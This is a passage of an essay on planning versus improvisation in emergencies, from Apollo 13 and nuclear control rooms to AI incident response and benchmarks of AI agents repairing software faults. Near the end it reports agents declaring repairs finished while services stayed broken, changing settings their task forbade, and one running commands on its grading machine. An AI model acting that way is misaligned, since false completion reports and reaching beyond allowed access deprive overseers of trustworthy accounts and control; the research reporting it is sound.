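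Two thermostatic switches should have cut off the heaters at about 80°F. The switches could safely interrupt a current at 30 volts, but Kennedy Space Center supplied 65 volts. North American Rockwell, the spacecraft's main contractor, had specified the higher voltage in 1965, but the tank's manufacturer, Beech Aircraft, never changed the switches to match. This had not mattered before because the heaters had only run in fairly full tanks, which stayed cold enough for the switches to remain closed. This time the switches began to open, and an electric arc probably welded them shut.

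Parts of the heater assembly may then have reached 1,000°F, which damaged the insulation on nearby wires. After that, the tank was dangerous whenever it contained oxygen and was powered on. The wires most likely short-circuited when the crew stirred the tank in flight. The board concluded that the special procedure "almost certainly set the stage for the accident".

Both this procedure and the adapter were new solutions to an unexpected problem with the same spacecraft.

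| | Emptying the oxygen tank | The carbon dioxide adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Officials from NASA, North American Rockwell and Beech, many of whom didn't know how long the heaters had run | Smylie's engineers, who also built and tested the device; the crew questioned unclear steps as they worked |
| Tests | None of the tank under these conditions; earlier tests of the switches never made them open at 65 volts | A full trial with real canisters, low air pressure and injected carbon dioxide |
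| Main assumption | The switches would turn off the heaters | The crew could build the device correctly from a spoken description |
| Warning signs | The temperature reading went off the scale, and current meters would have shown that the switches had not opened, but nobody noticed | Low pressure differences in the chamber revealed the bypass problem |
| How a fault would show | Not until the damaged wires failed | A rising carbon dioxide reading in the cabin |

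The officials who reviewed the tank procedure had some reason to think it was safe, because the heaters' voltage and current stayed within the written limits. But the switches didn't meet the specification those limits were based on, so a procedure could follow the documents and still wreck the tank. The chamber test was better evidence because it didn't rely on the documents being right.

Staff at Kennedy had two weeks until launch and a tank in front of them, whereas the adapter was working about a day and a half after the explosion, in a spacecraft no engineer could reach. Lack of time therefore doesn't explain the difference. The Kennedy staff probably saw their task as awkward but routine, and so had less reason to test their method.

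The improvisation was only one of several causes. The Apollo 13 Review Board blamed an unusual combination of mistakes and a "somewhat deficient and unforgiving design". Still, the wrong switches had been harmless until somebody used the tank in a new way. Faults of this kind are a particular danger of improvising, because a new procedure can put equipment in conditions that nobody has tested.

### How researchers have interpreted the rescue

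Organisation scholars have tended not to treat planning and improvisation as alternatives. Claus Rerup, in *Houston, We Have a Problem* (2001), used Apollo 13 to argue that organisations become resilient through both. The record supports this fairly well. NASA had the larger tanks, the Earth-and-Sun sightings and perhaps the bag around the canister because of earlier planning, but none of these would have brought the crew home without a good deal of new work.

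Mark Stein's *The Critical Period of Disasters* (2004) compared Apollo 13 with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Stein argued that how people make sense of events once a disaster has begun depends on their ability to tolerate anxiety. People who can't tolerate it may cling to a reassuring explanation. Aaron's telephone call fits this idea, since a faulty instrument was a much more comforting diagnosis than a failing spacecraft. Comparing a success with a failure is more informative than studying a success alone, but the two emergencies differed in equipment, training and available time, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in outcome came from how people handled their anxiety. Researchers who know the outcome may also be too quick to see calm in the successful team and denial in the other.

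Francis and Tsekouras looked for features of NASA that other organisations could copy. They analysed more than five hours of BBC recordings and 18 other sources, including official documents, films and oral histories, and identified eight capabilities:

1. Senior managers who put good engineering above rank
2. A shared method for solving problems
3. Up-to-date information available to everyone who might help
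4. Extensive simulations, with follow-up when people failed them
5. Clear ownership of decisions
6. Specialist teams that could innovate in detail while working towards the same goal
7. Individuals who had shown they could perform under stress
8. A habit of paying close attention to one another's work

Mission Control's shared problem-solving method came from a commercial training course called Kepner-Tregoe, which taught people to define a problem, analyse its cause and test possible solutions in a fixed order. The introductory course took five days. Francis and Tsekouras believe that all the key decision-makers in Mission Control had taken the training, and that it let people who had never worked together form effective teams quickly. NASA also had a rule that the flight director could take any action necessary for the crew's safety and the mission's success. Managers who disagreed during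 a flight could overrule him only by firing him.

The list is plausible, but there is little evidence that these eight capabilities saved the crew. Francis and Tsekouras call the support for the list "nascent" and present it as the start of a conversation. They studied one organisation during one success and relied heavily on participants' later explanations of why they had succeeded. The Apollo programme presumably also had most of these capabilities two weeks before launch, when staff at Kennedy overheated the tank and officials from three organisations failed to see the danger. The capabilities may have been stronger in Houston than at Kennedy, but the study didn't compare the two.

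### What one success cannot prove

The crew were lucky that the tank failed when it did. If it had exploded two days later, two of the astronauts could have been on the Moon and the third alone in orbit in a ship without power. Houston would have had the same people, simulators and training, but the crew would almost certainly have died. Luck may have mattered on the way home too. Henry Pohl, who was responsible for the command module's small thrusters, recalled that their propellant came within 2°F of freezing. If it had frozen, the crew would have been unable to steer during re-entry.

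Nobody can rerun the flight with better checklists and no improvisation, or with the same engineers and no simulations. The record can show that a particular preparation was useful, as Legler's work on the power connection was, but not what the engineers would have done without it. Without his work, they might have worked out the connection in an afternoon or missed it.

People retell the story of Apollo 13 because the crew survived, but their survival doesn't show that everything the rescuers did helped. Teams that lost their crews may have been just as inventive, and others may never have had the chance to try. Goodman gives the example of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up during re-entry in 2003 because of damage to its heat protection. He thinks that if NASA had recognised the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, the crew might have been able to stretch their supplies until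 another shuttle could reach them. Despite NASA's decades of experience, its engineers couldn't devise a rescue because they hadn't recognised the emergency.

To estimate how often improvisation helps, researchers would need a set of emergencies chosen without regard to how they ended, including small, little-known ones such as a tank that won't empty.

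## Theories of when improvisation works

Goodman's case for scripted responses during launch and re-entry is part of a wider rule that the response should depend on the time available. Once the crew have stabilised the craft and the ground team know its condition, there may be time to devise something new. The phase of flight is only a rough guide to urgency, since Goodman notes that some failures in orbit are just as urgent. Scripts also have limits, and he thinks little or nothing could have saved the crew of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, even if someone had noticed the burning booster seal after lift-off.

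### The time inequality

The rule amounts to an inequality, with every time in hours and the deadline counted from the start of the failure:

**time to notice + time to devise + time to test + time to apply < time until irreversible harm**

Irreversible harm is harm that no later repair can undo, such as a death or the publication of private data.

The restart of Apollo 13's command module met this condition. By Goodman's timeline, the craft reached the atmosphere almost 87 hours after the oxygen tank failed. Controllers needed about three quarters of an hour to understand the emergency. Another 63 hours passed before they had a tested restart plan, and carrying it out took six and a half. That adds up to about 70 hours, leaving roughly 16 to read the plan to the crew and let them study it. The carbon dioxide adapter had an earlier deadline, but it was running about 38 hours after the accident.

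The invented medical chatbot misread laboratory results after a video taught people to paste them in a new layout. Suppose staff need 10 hours to notice the fault, 6 to devise a fix, 4 to test it and 1 to apply it, or 21 hours in all. If the first user is likely to take a dangerous dose after 12 hours, the fix would come nine hours too late.

The runbook's strict filter takes half an hour to switch on, so it could be working after 10½ hours. The filter doesn't fix the fault, but it extends the deadline for fixing it. If the company can tolerate blocking many good answers for three days, staff have 72 hours to do the remaining 11 hours of work. The lunar module gave the Apollo engineers time in much the same way. However, containment can't make up for slow detection. If staff had taken 13 hours to notice the fault, even the filter would have come too late for that first user.

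The inequality applies less well to a chatbot than to a spacecraft. The three astronauts shared one deadline, but a chatbot may harm a few more users with each hour of delay. Its developer therefore needs to estimate how fast harm accumulates as well as when it begins.

Developers can shorten several of these times before anything goes wrong. Better monitoring helps them notice a fault sooner, and having a test replica ready speeds up testing. AI developers have one advantage over the Apollo engineers, because they can copy a model exactly and try a new prompt on the copy within minutes. But they can't copy its users or all the outside systems that an agent might reach.

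Sometimes a situation is unfamiliar and there is too little time to design a procedure. Suarez and Montes (2020), in *Building Organizational Resilience*, suggest simple rules for decisions that people must make faster than usual. They studied a six-person climb of Everest's Kangshung Face, in which Montes took part. The expedition leader at base camp didn't know enough to make timely decisions about climbing a 4,000-foot wall of rock and ice, so the climbers agreed that whoever was first on the rope would decide.

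Suarez and Montes found that the climbers adopted simple rules like the rope rule because they needed speed, and improvised because conditions were unfamiliar. This evidence comes from a single expedition. The climbers needed several dinners to agree on the rope rule, so simple rules take preparation too. A comparable rule for AI staff might be to revoke an agent's credentials whenever nobody can explain what it is doing.

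### Tight and loose coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, he sorts systems by two properties. In systems with complex interactions, small failures can combine in ways that designers and operators didn't foresee. In tightly coupled systems, trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Perrow thinks serious accidents are rare but unavoidable in systems with both properties.

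A university is loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can teach the class or the students can wait until next week. In a tightly coupled system such as a chemical plant, the process can't wait, its steps must happen in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Staff have little time to look for a substitute, and few substitutes would fit. Perrow therefore expected designers of such systems to provide substitutes in advance. He thought suitable substitutes were often "fortuitously available" in loosely coupled systems.

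Apollo 13 only partly fits this. Perrow classes space missions as both complex and tightly coupled, and the lunar module's enlarged tanks were the kind of built-in substitute he had in mind. But nobody had packed the plastic bags, card and tape for cleaning the air. The crew had time to improvise with them because carbon dioxide built up over many hours. When the fuel cells failed, the crew had almost no time and depended on a lunar module that was already there. Coupling can evidently vary between parts of the same emergency.

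Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but consider him too pessimistic, because designers can often loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. An AI developer could similarly hold an agent's payments for an hour before sending them. In terms of the inequality, this would give staff an extra hour before the harm became irreversible.

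*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites an argument by Maas that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex, opaque and fast, and because their developers pursue several goals at once while racing one another. The remedies it lists include limits on how independently and quickly AI systems can act.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment must explain the interactions involved. This matters because the same model can be part of very different systems. A person who reads a chatbot's answer can think before acting on it, but an agent with access to a company's database may delete records before anyone sees its plan.

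### Improvising from familiar materials

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, compared improvisation to jazz. Kendra and Wachtendorf, in *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, quote his description of it as "a transformation of some original model". A musician embellishes a simple tune, then builds on the embellishments and moves further from the original. On this view, people improvise well when they know their materials thoroughly and have many earlier patterns to adapt. The Apollo 13 adapter fits this view, since NASA staff had apparently put a bag around a canister during training.

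The rest of the team also has to understand the new idea. *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management*, by McEntire, Boudrot and colleagues, cites Weick's study of the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire in Montana as an example of the danger of sticking to routine. As the flames closed in, the foreman lit a fire in the grass ahead of him and lay down in the burnt patch. He called his crew to join him, but the idea made no sense to them and they ran. The foreman survived, and 13 men died.

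Experience can also lead people to choose the wrong solution. Grøtan, Størseth and colleagues (2008), in *Resilience, Adaptation and Improvisation*, warn that this may happen when people make sense of a new event through past ones. An engineer who has fixed ten faults by rolling back a model may try another rollback when the cause is a change in what users are typing. The paper recommends training people on varied, unexpected scenarios and giving them rapid feedback on what their actions do.

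### Room to stretch

Familiarity with the materials doesn't help much if an incident uses up the available staff or equipment. David Woods, who studies how people manage complex systems, calls the ability to stretch beyond normal limits "graceful extensibility". *How much did that outage cost?*, a post on the software blog Surfing Complexity, explains his idea using the shortage of hospital masks in March 2020. A hospital could deploy masks from its own stockpile, mobilise spares from elsewhere in its network, or generate a new supply. During an AI incident, a developer might call in reserve staff, borrow experts from another company, or build a tool that lets each person check more conversations.

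California's electricity crisis of 2000–2001 is an example of stretching. Boin and van Eeten (2013), in *The Resilient Organization*, describe how the state's grid operator could face a day with forecast demand of 42,000 megawatts and only 32,000 scheduled. It was supposed to arrange only about the last 1 per cent at short notice, but on such a day it had to find almost a quarter.

The operators brought planners and analysts into the control room and adapted planning models to compare options as events unfolded. They also phoned electricity generators off the record, which was illegal, to warn them that the grid might collapse. Blackouts stayed at about the level of earlier years.

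Boin and van Eeten attribute much of this to improvisation, but the operators spoke of luck. Boin and van Eeten also point out that researchers tend to call an organisation resilient because it survived, and then use its resilience to explain its survival. A fair test of Woods's idea would measure an organisation's spare capacity before the crisis and see whether it predicted the outcome.

### Why preparedness and improvisation need each other

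McEntire and colleagues quote the sociologist Gary Kreps's conclusion that "Improvisation and preparedness go hand in hand". Kreps argued that responders need preparedness for clarity and efficiency, and improvisation for flexibility when conditions change.

In *Improvising Disaster in the City of Jazz*, an essay for the US Social Science Research Council, disaster researchers Tricia Wachtendorf and James Kendra give two reasons why planning might help people improvise. A plan that deals smoothly with expected problems leaves people free to work on the unexpected ones. Planning together also teaches people what their colleagues can do.

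The main example is New York's emergency operations centre, which the city lost in the attacks of September 11, 2001. Officials had no backup site, so they set up a new centre in a police academy library and later moved it to a pier on the Hudson River. The city had chosen that pier for a bioterrorism drill on September 12. Staff from different agencies also knew one another from earlier exercises, and they agreed on what the centre was for.

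The response to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans in 2005 was more mixed. The Coast Guard let its commanders in the field act fairly independently, and its crews rescued an estimated 22,000 people. But according to early reports, trucks full of ice waited at their destinations while people phoned head office for instructions. McEntire and colleagues note that New Orleans had a very detailed hurricane plan but couldn't carry it out. Having a plan is therefore poor evidence of the kind of preparedness Kreps meant.

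*Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* (Kendra and Wachtendorf, 2007) distinguishes three kinds of improvisation by what happens to an organisation's existing capacity.

| Kind | What people do | Real example | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive | Recreate a capacity they have lost | New York officials set up another emergency centre | Staff replace a broken monitoring system with searches of the raw logs |
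| Adaptive | Change an existing capacity to meet new demands | Apollo controllers altered the procedure for releasing the lunar module | Staff change a runbook for spam accounts so that it stops runaway agents |
| Creative | Build a capacity for which they have no adequate model | Boat crews evacuated hundreds of thousands of people from Manhattan without a plan | Staff invent a way to detect agents passing hidden messages to one another |

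Some cases fit more than one kind of improvisation. The Apollo 13 adapter restored an old capacity, cleaning the air, but did so by a largely new method. Kendra and Wachtendorf think nobody can learn to improvise from a checklist, although people can learn the principles and develop the skill through exercises.

### Diminishing returns from more runbooks

If developers need both runbooks and improvisation, they have to decide how many runbooks to write. A simple illustrative calculation, not based on data from real incidents, shows why each additional runbook tends to be worth less.

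Suppose an AI product can fail in 1,000 ways, each occurring at a rate proportional to 1 divided by its frequency rank. The most common failure then happens twice as often as the second and 100 times as often as the hundredth. The developer writes one runbook per type, starting with the most common. The share of incidents that n runbooks cover is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) divided by the same sum taken up to 1/1,000.

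| Procedures written | Incidents covered, one type per procedure | Harm covered if rarer types do more damage | Incidents covered, five types per procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48% | 2% | 69% |
| 100 | 69% | 10% | 91% |
| 200 | 79% | 20% | 100% |

The first runbook covers 13% of incidents, but the 200th covers less than 0.1%. A developer with 200 runbooks and 100 incidents a year would still face about 21 incidents that no runbook covers. Somebody must also keep all 200 up to date as the product changes.

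If the damage from an incident rises in proportion to the rank of its type, as in the third column of the table, an incident of the thousandth type does 1,000 times as much damage as one of the first. Every type then contributes equally to the total harm, so 20 runbooks cover only 2% of it. If rare failures really are this much worse, a developer could handle most of its incidents by runbook and still be unprepared for most of the harm.

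The last column is more encouraging. Dulac and colleagues point out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every reason a ship might sink. Symptom-based procedures apply the same idea. Goodman likewise recommends simple procedures for switching spacecraft systems on and off, which crews can verify before a flight and use in many emergencies. If each procedure covers five types of failure, 20 of them cover as many types as 100 runbooks written for one type each. But broad procedures for AI will often contain an incident without fixing its cause.

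The calculation flatters runbooks in one respect, because it assumes that their writers know all 1,000 types and how common each one is.

### The case against improvisation

Boin and van Eeten describe a disagreement about how much organisations should rely on improvisation. Researchers who study organisations with very good safety records regard it as "the last 5%", for use when everything else has failed, while crisis researchers consider it essential to any response. There are good reasons for the more cautious view.

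A procedure devised during an incident has usually been tested less than one written beforehand, and responders may apply it to a system they don't fully understand. Grøtan and colleagues say that improvisation can solve a problem but can also create or worsen one, as it did with Apollo 13's oxygen tank. For instance, an AI team in a hurry might add a filter that blocks dangerous medical answers but also hides the advice to call an ambulance.

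Fatigue makes such mistakes more likely. New procedures tend to depend on the few people who know the system best, and those people may already have been awake all night. A runbook is easier to hand to a rested colleague. McEntire and colleagues note that plans help people perform adequately where they lack expertise.

Several people may also improvise at once without telling each other. Kendra and Wachtendorf warn that one person improvising alone can throw a response into confusion. After the September 11 attacks, some rescuers went to the World Trade Center without being called and started work without telling the commanders. McEntire and colleagues ask whether anyone died as a result but don't have an answer.

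Clear authority is hard to arrange in the systems that worried Perrow most, those that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for fast decisions from the centre, where people can see the whole system, but complex interactions call for decisions by operators close to the fault. Perrow found no clear way to have both. In an AI company, an engineer who understands a strange failure may need an executive's approval to shut down the product, and the executive may not understand why a shutdown is necessary.

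Finally, the people who respond to a failure usually have to keep the service running as well. *How Complex Systems Fail* describes operators as both producers and defenders against failure, and calls every action they take a gamble. Employers can influence which risks operators take. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch deadline for the International Space Station, although managers claimed safety came first.

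An AI developer loses money and customers while its product is offline, so staff have a motive to try one more fix before shutting it down. A rule that requires them to shut it down at a set level of harm protects them from that pressure. They can still improvise a repair afterwards, when delay costs money but no longer puts users at risk.

### Predictions for AI systems

Most of these ideas come from spacecraft, power plants and disasters, so applying them to AI is speculative. But each suggests a claim that researchers could test.

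| Basis | Claim about AI incidents | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman's rule | New procedures succeed more often when staff have contained the incident first | They succeed just as often without containment |
| Perrow on coupling | When agents act faster than staff can intervene, fallbacks arranged in advance limit the harm and improvised ones rarely do | Staff regularly find good substitutes during such incidents |
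| Weick on familiar materials | Teams that regularly work with a model's logs, prompts and tools devise better fixes than teams that know them only from documents | Both kinds of team do equally well on unfamiliar failures |
| Woods on stretching | Teams with spare staff and computing power cope better when an incident is bigger than planned | Teams already at their limit cope just as well |
| Kreps on preparedness | Teams that have practised their runbooks also respond better to unfamiliar incidents | Practice makes them slower to abandon a runbook that doesn't fit |
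| Wachtendorf and Kendra's three kinds | Creative improvisation takes longer and fails more often than the reproductive or adaptive kinds | Time and success rates are similar for all three |
| The case against improvisation | Changes devised during an incident cause more new faults than rehearsed changes do | Rehearsed changes cause just as many |

Kreps's claim matters most to developers deciding how to spend their safety budgets. If he is right, practising runbooks also improves the response to surprises. If practice instead makes people rigid, developers will need separate training for incidents that no runbook fits.

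Researchers can't test these claims simply by comparing improvised responses with scripted ones. Responders tend to improvise when an incident is strange or a runbook has already failed, so improvisation would look worse even if it helped. A fair comparison would give similar teams the same unfamiliar failure and vary only their preparation.

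## Experiments on written procedures and on training for surprise

Most controlled experiments on emergency procedures use emergencies that experts already know how to handle. These experiments can show whether a written list helps people carry out known steps more reliably. Fewer researchers have tested whether people can work out steps that nobody has written down.

### Checklists in simulated medical emergencies

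Some of the clearest evidence for written procedures comes from surgery. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), Arriaga, Bader, Wong and colleagues studied operating teams from a teaching hospital and two community hospitals. The trial put 17 teams through 106 simulated crises, according to HealthDay's *Checklists Up Performance in Operating-Room Crises*. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest. The crises included severe allergic reactions, air in the bloodstream and cardiac arrest, according to NEJM Clinician.

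*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* reports that teams missed 23% of life-saving steps when working from memory, but only 6% when using checklists. Every team worked both ways, so differences in skill between teams can't easily explain the gap. The paper also describes two similar simulation studies. In intensive care, checklists raised the number of key steps staff performed from seven to nine. On a surgical ward, a written aid cut the share of critical steps staff missed from 33% to 10%. These aids probably help partly because stress makes people worse at paying attention and remembering what they know.

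Checklists don't always help, however. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* describes a randomised trial in which primary care staff handled simulated emergencies at their own workplaces. The checklists made no significant difference. Staff used an adrenaline injector incorrectly in 76% of cases, and many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask. A checklist can remind people to do these things but can't give them the skill. Similarly, an AI company's runbook may include a step for restoring an earlier model, but that won't help much if nobody on duty has ever done it.

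In Arriaga's trial, doctors already knew the right treatment for every crisis, and the researchers measured how much of that treatment each team delivered. The trial therefore supports writing runbooks for failures that a developer can foresee, but it provides no evidence about unforeseen failures.

### Training pilots for surprises

People may also struggle with a known emergency when it arrives in an unexpected form. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) notes that pilots in several fatal airline crashes had failed to apply skills learned in training. Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, investigated this in a 2013 simulator study. The airline pilots they tested responded well when a familiar emergency followed the pattern practised in training, and less reliably when it didn't. The study revealed a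 weakness in the usual training but didn't test a better kind.

In a 2018 Dutch experiment, researchers divided 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten and gave both groups 14 practice runs in a simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft largely unfamiliar to them. Both groups practised handling an engine failure and a rudder failure. The first group knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each exercise several times in a row. The second group knew only that something would go wrong, and the researchers mixed up the order of their exercises and varied details such as the wind and the moment of failure.

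Both groups then took the same test. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each failure separately but never together, and hadn't practised landing with either. If they flew too slowly with one engine pushing harder than the other, the aircraft would roll uncontrollably. They had to work out a safe way to land, such as keeping their speed up or descending steeply with little power.

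Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group had reacted to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse.

The researchers also gave the pilots a surprise unrelated to their practice, an airspeed indicator that gradually began to read too low. This time they found no significant difference between the groups. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots principles they could apply to a new combination of faults, without making them noticeably better at handling surprises in general.

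This qualifies Kreps's claim that preparedness and improvisation go together. Practice can help people improvise, but the benefit depends on the kind of practice and may be limited to problems that share principles with the exercises. An AI developer that wanted to copy the more successful training could tell staff in each drill only that users were complaining, and change the cause each time.

The experiment was small, and the researchers moved three pilots between groups to balance their experience, so the assignment wasn't entirely random. Practice lasted about half an hour and the test came soon afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the advantage would last until a real emergency months later.

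### Nuclear crews whose procedures fell short

Operators in American nuclear control rooms must follow detailed written procedures during an emergency. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied whether the operators also had to reason for themselves. They filmed up to 11 crews from each of two plants in training simulators. Each plant ran its own versions of two emergencies, and the researchers analysed 38 cases.

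In the first emergency, reactor coolant leaked into the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor after a shutdown. At one plant, a step in the procedures required crews to find and isolate the leak but didn't explain how. The other plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but crews couldn't always reach it by following the links from one procedure to the next. That procedure also didn't cover a second leak, from the heat removal system into another cooling system.

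Most crews used plant diagrams and alarm printouts to look for the leaks on their own, while they also had to keep working through the official steps to cool the reactor. Some crews noticed that they were going in a loop through the procedures, and they found another route to the steps they needed.

In the second emergency, the plant lost the water supply that normally carries heat away from the reactor, while a relief valve leaked elsewhere. The procedures gave no help with the valve, but most crews found the leak, even though cooling from their own actions could have explained some of the same readings.

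The two plants' versions of this emergency also tested how crews used their own judgement. At one plant, a note in the procedures allowed crews to switch on a safety system if conditions got worse. Most crews didn't realise the choice was theirs and let conditions deteriorate until the procedures gave a more explicit instruction. An AI runbook could have the same weakness if it allows the on-call responder to shut down a product "if necessary" but gives a definite threshold elsewhere.

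At the other plant, crews restored the water supply and then had to return to an earlier procedure. Some of its steps would have undone the repair, and most crews saw this and skipped them. But the steps they considered skipping included starting a safety system, and two crews decided not to start it. Their reasoning was sensible in principle, but they had initially mistaken signs of the leaking valve for the effects of normal cooling.

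In each version of each emergency, at least one crew (about a tenth of those taking part) had difficulty finding the source of the problem and responding to it. Roth and colleagues concluded that crews need to assess the situation and plan their own response even when they have detailed procedures.

The study supports that conclusion well, because the researchers could see where the written procedures no longer covered the situation and what the crews did next. It doesn't show how often procedures fall short in real emergencies, because the researchers chose difficult emergencies. They also had no comparison group with different procedures or training, so they couldn't measure how much either contributed to the crews' success.

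### AI agents with written procedures

Several research teams have tested AI agents as incident responders, mostly on failures in ordinary software such as online shops. These trials are useful because developers may want agents to help during an incident, and because researchers can rerun an agent on the same failure with and without a procedure, which they can't do with people who remember the first attempt.

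In *Flow-of-Action*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an agent that searches a library of written diagnostic procedures, turns the best match into code and runs it. They tested it on 90 failures they created in a demonstration shop, about ten for each of nine types of fault. They scored the agent on its average accuracy in identifying the location and type of each fault, with a small penalty for wrong answers. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, the agent scored 54 out of 100 with the procedures and 15 without them.

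Those procedures combined an order of work with facts about how particular faults appear in the data, so the result may support runbooks less strongly than it appears to. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) separated the two by giving GPT-5.2 the same evidence about each failure and varying only its instructions. To solve a case, the model had to get every requested detail right, such as the faulty component, the type of fault and the time it began.

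The order of work was a fixed five-step procedure. The facts were rules for telling faults apart. Another AI process had drawn these rules from an analysis of the agent's performance on one installation of a shopping system, and Gopal and Krishnan tested them on a second installation of the same system. The numbers of solved cases below are calculated from the percentages and differences they report.

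| Instructions | Cases solved, out of 78 |
|---|---|
| Five-step procedure only | 11 |
| Neither procedure nor rules | 22 |
| Procedure and rules | 28 |
| Rules only | 33 |

The agent did better without the five-step procedure, whether or not it had the rules. Much of the harm may have come from one instruction, which told the agent to favour whichever fault had started first. Removing only that instruction produced a net gain of eight cases. After correction for the number of comparisons, the differences due to the procedure could still be due to chance, but the gain from adding the rules to the procedure remained statistically significant.

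The two trials may conflict less than they seem to, because GPT-3.5 was a much weaker model and may have needed more help with the order of work. Both trials suggest that agents benefit from knowledge of the particular system. The results for RCAFlow, a third system that Gopal and Krishnan describe, also support this. On three sets of failures, it solved 34% to 47% of cases with its written fault-handling rules and 10% to 16% without them. Runbooks for AI agents may therefore help more if they describe what each known fault looks like than if they give a general method for investigating.

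An agent can also fail by not following a procedure properly. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 troubleshooting guides that Microsoft engineers use often. Many had faults such as missing values or an unclear next step. The researchers built a tool that suggests improvements to the guides and a separate system that carries out the guides' steps. Using GPT-4.1, the system succeeded about 94% of the time.

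One of the guides, for a drop in a service's availability, shows the limit of that success. It mainly checks whether the error is a known one, whether a recent code change caused it, and whether another service caused it. If none of these explains the problem, the guide ends and an engineer takes over. The invented medical runbook stops similarly when the log of recent changes is empty. An agent that follows such a guide perfectly will reach that point sooner but still won't have a solution.

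If no procedure in its library matches a failure, Pei's agent drafts a new one based on the existing ones. Pei and colleagues show one such draft, for a type of fault that was not among their nine, and describe it as imprecise but heading in the right direction. They don't report how often these drafts lead to a correct diagnosis, which is the result that would matter most here.

### AI agents facing new kinds of failure

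*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Agents were given 90 failures to diagnose and repair in working cloud systems, and they tried each one three times. Of the 90, 34 came from earlier collections of test problems, and another 13 were of kinds those collections lacked, including disk faults and overloads that continue after their trigger is gone.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis and repair: earlier problems | Correct diagnosis and repair: new kinds | Repair alone: earlier problems | Repair alone: new kinds |
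|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 28% | 72% | 74% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 18% | 83% | 59% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 58% | 15% | 67% | 41% |

All three agents did much worse on the new kinds of failure when they had to get both the diagnosis and the repair right. Claude Code repaired the new failures about as often as the earlier ones, but without correctly explaining what had gone wrong. Clark and colleagues saw agents do this by matching a symptom to a familiar remedy, or by trying one change after another until the trouble stopped. Such a repair can be enough for containment, but staff who don't know the cause can't be confident that the failure won't return.

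In one of the new problems, a disk intermittently failed to return data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling on every attempt, and neither looked at the disk. The experience that helps these agents with common faults may have misled them here, much as Grøtan and colleagues warn it can mislead people.

Thirteen problems are too few for precise conclusions. For example, Claude Code's combined score on the new failures rose from 28% to 49% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, which should make diagnosis harder. The new problems were also more complex than many of the earlier ones, so the lower scores may reflect difficulty as much as unfamiliarity. A better comparison would match familiar and unfamiliar failures for difficulty.

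Later models still leave many failures unrepaired. In October 2026, *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues) reported 3,000 attempts by ten models to repair 20 faults in realistic business software. The best result was 64%, from GPT-6 Astra at one of its settings. The agents had an hour for each fault and little information beyond the task.

Agents often found a remedy quickly, typically making their first correct change within about three and a half minutes. In 55% of the attempts that the researchers could trace, agents made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent declared the work finished while the service was still unhealthy. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent had made a further change that broke its own repair. Letting the models reason for longer raised the average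 success rate only from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost.

### Whether agents could supply the capacity to improvise

AI agents could shorten the time it takes to devise a response, which is one part of the time inequality. They can read logs quickly at any hour, and several agents could explore different explanations at once. This might give a small developer something like a reserve team that it couldn't afford to employ.

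AI agents may know less about a system than its engineers do. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) compares current agents to engineers hired for a single incident, because agents usually start with no memory of earlier ones. If Weick is right that people improvise best with familiar materials, agents will need good records of past failures. But those records can suggest the wrong answer. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent for finding the causes of failures in large computer systems. The agent therefore uses past incidents as a source of hypotheses and must check each one against current evidence.

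Agents' proposals also need checks before and after anyone applies them. The experiments suggest several:

- Staff should ask for the evidence behind a diagnosis and for an observation that would prove it wrong.
- They should try the repair on a test replica under realistic use. Fu and colleagues checked whether each service stayed healthy for three minutes after the agent had finished. They also restarted the affected part or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair held.
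- The agent's permissions should cover only what the repair needs. In 448 of the failed attempts in *Incident-Arena*, an agent changed a setting that the task didn't allow it to change.
- Something other than the agent should decide whether the repair worked, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter that test. In an early version of one *Incident-Arena* task, an agent managed to run its own commands on the machine that graded it.

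These checks are needed even when the diagnosis is correct. Fu and colleagues cite a trial called R2Act in which agents proposed an invalid remedy for 40% to 62% of the failures they had diagnosed correctly. They also cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93% of failures and the best automated system 18%. Those figures come from particular tasks and models, but they are a reason to keep experienced people involved.

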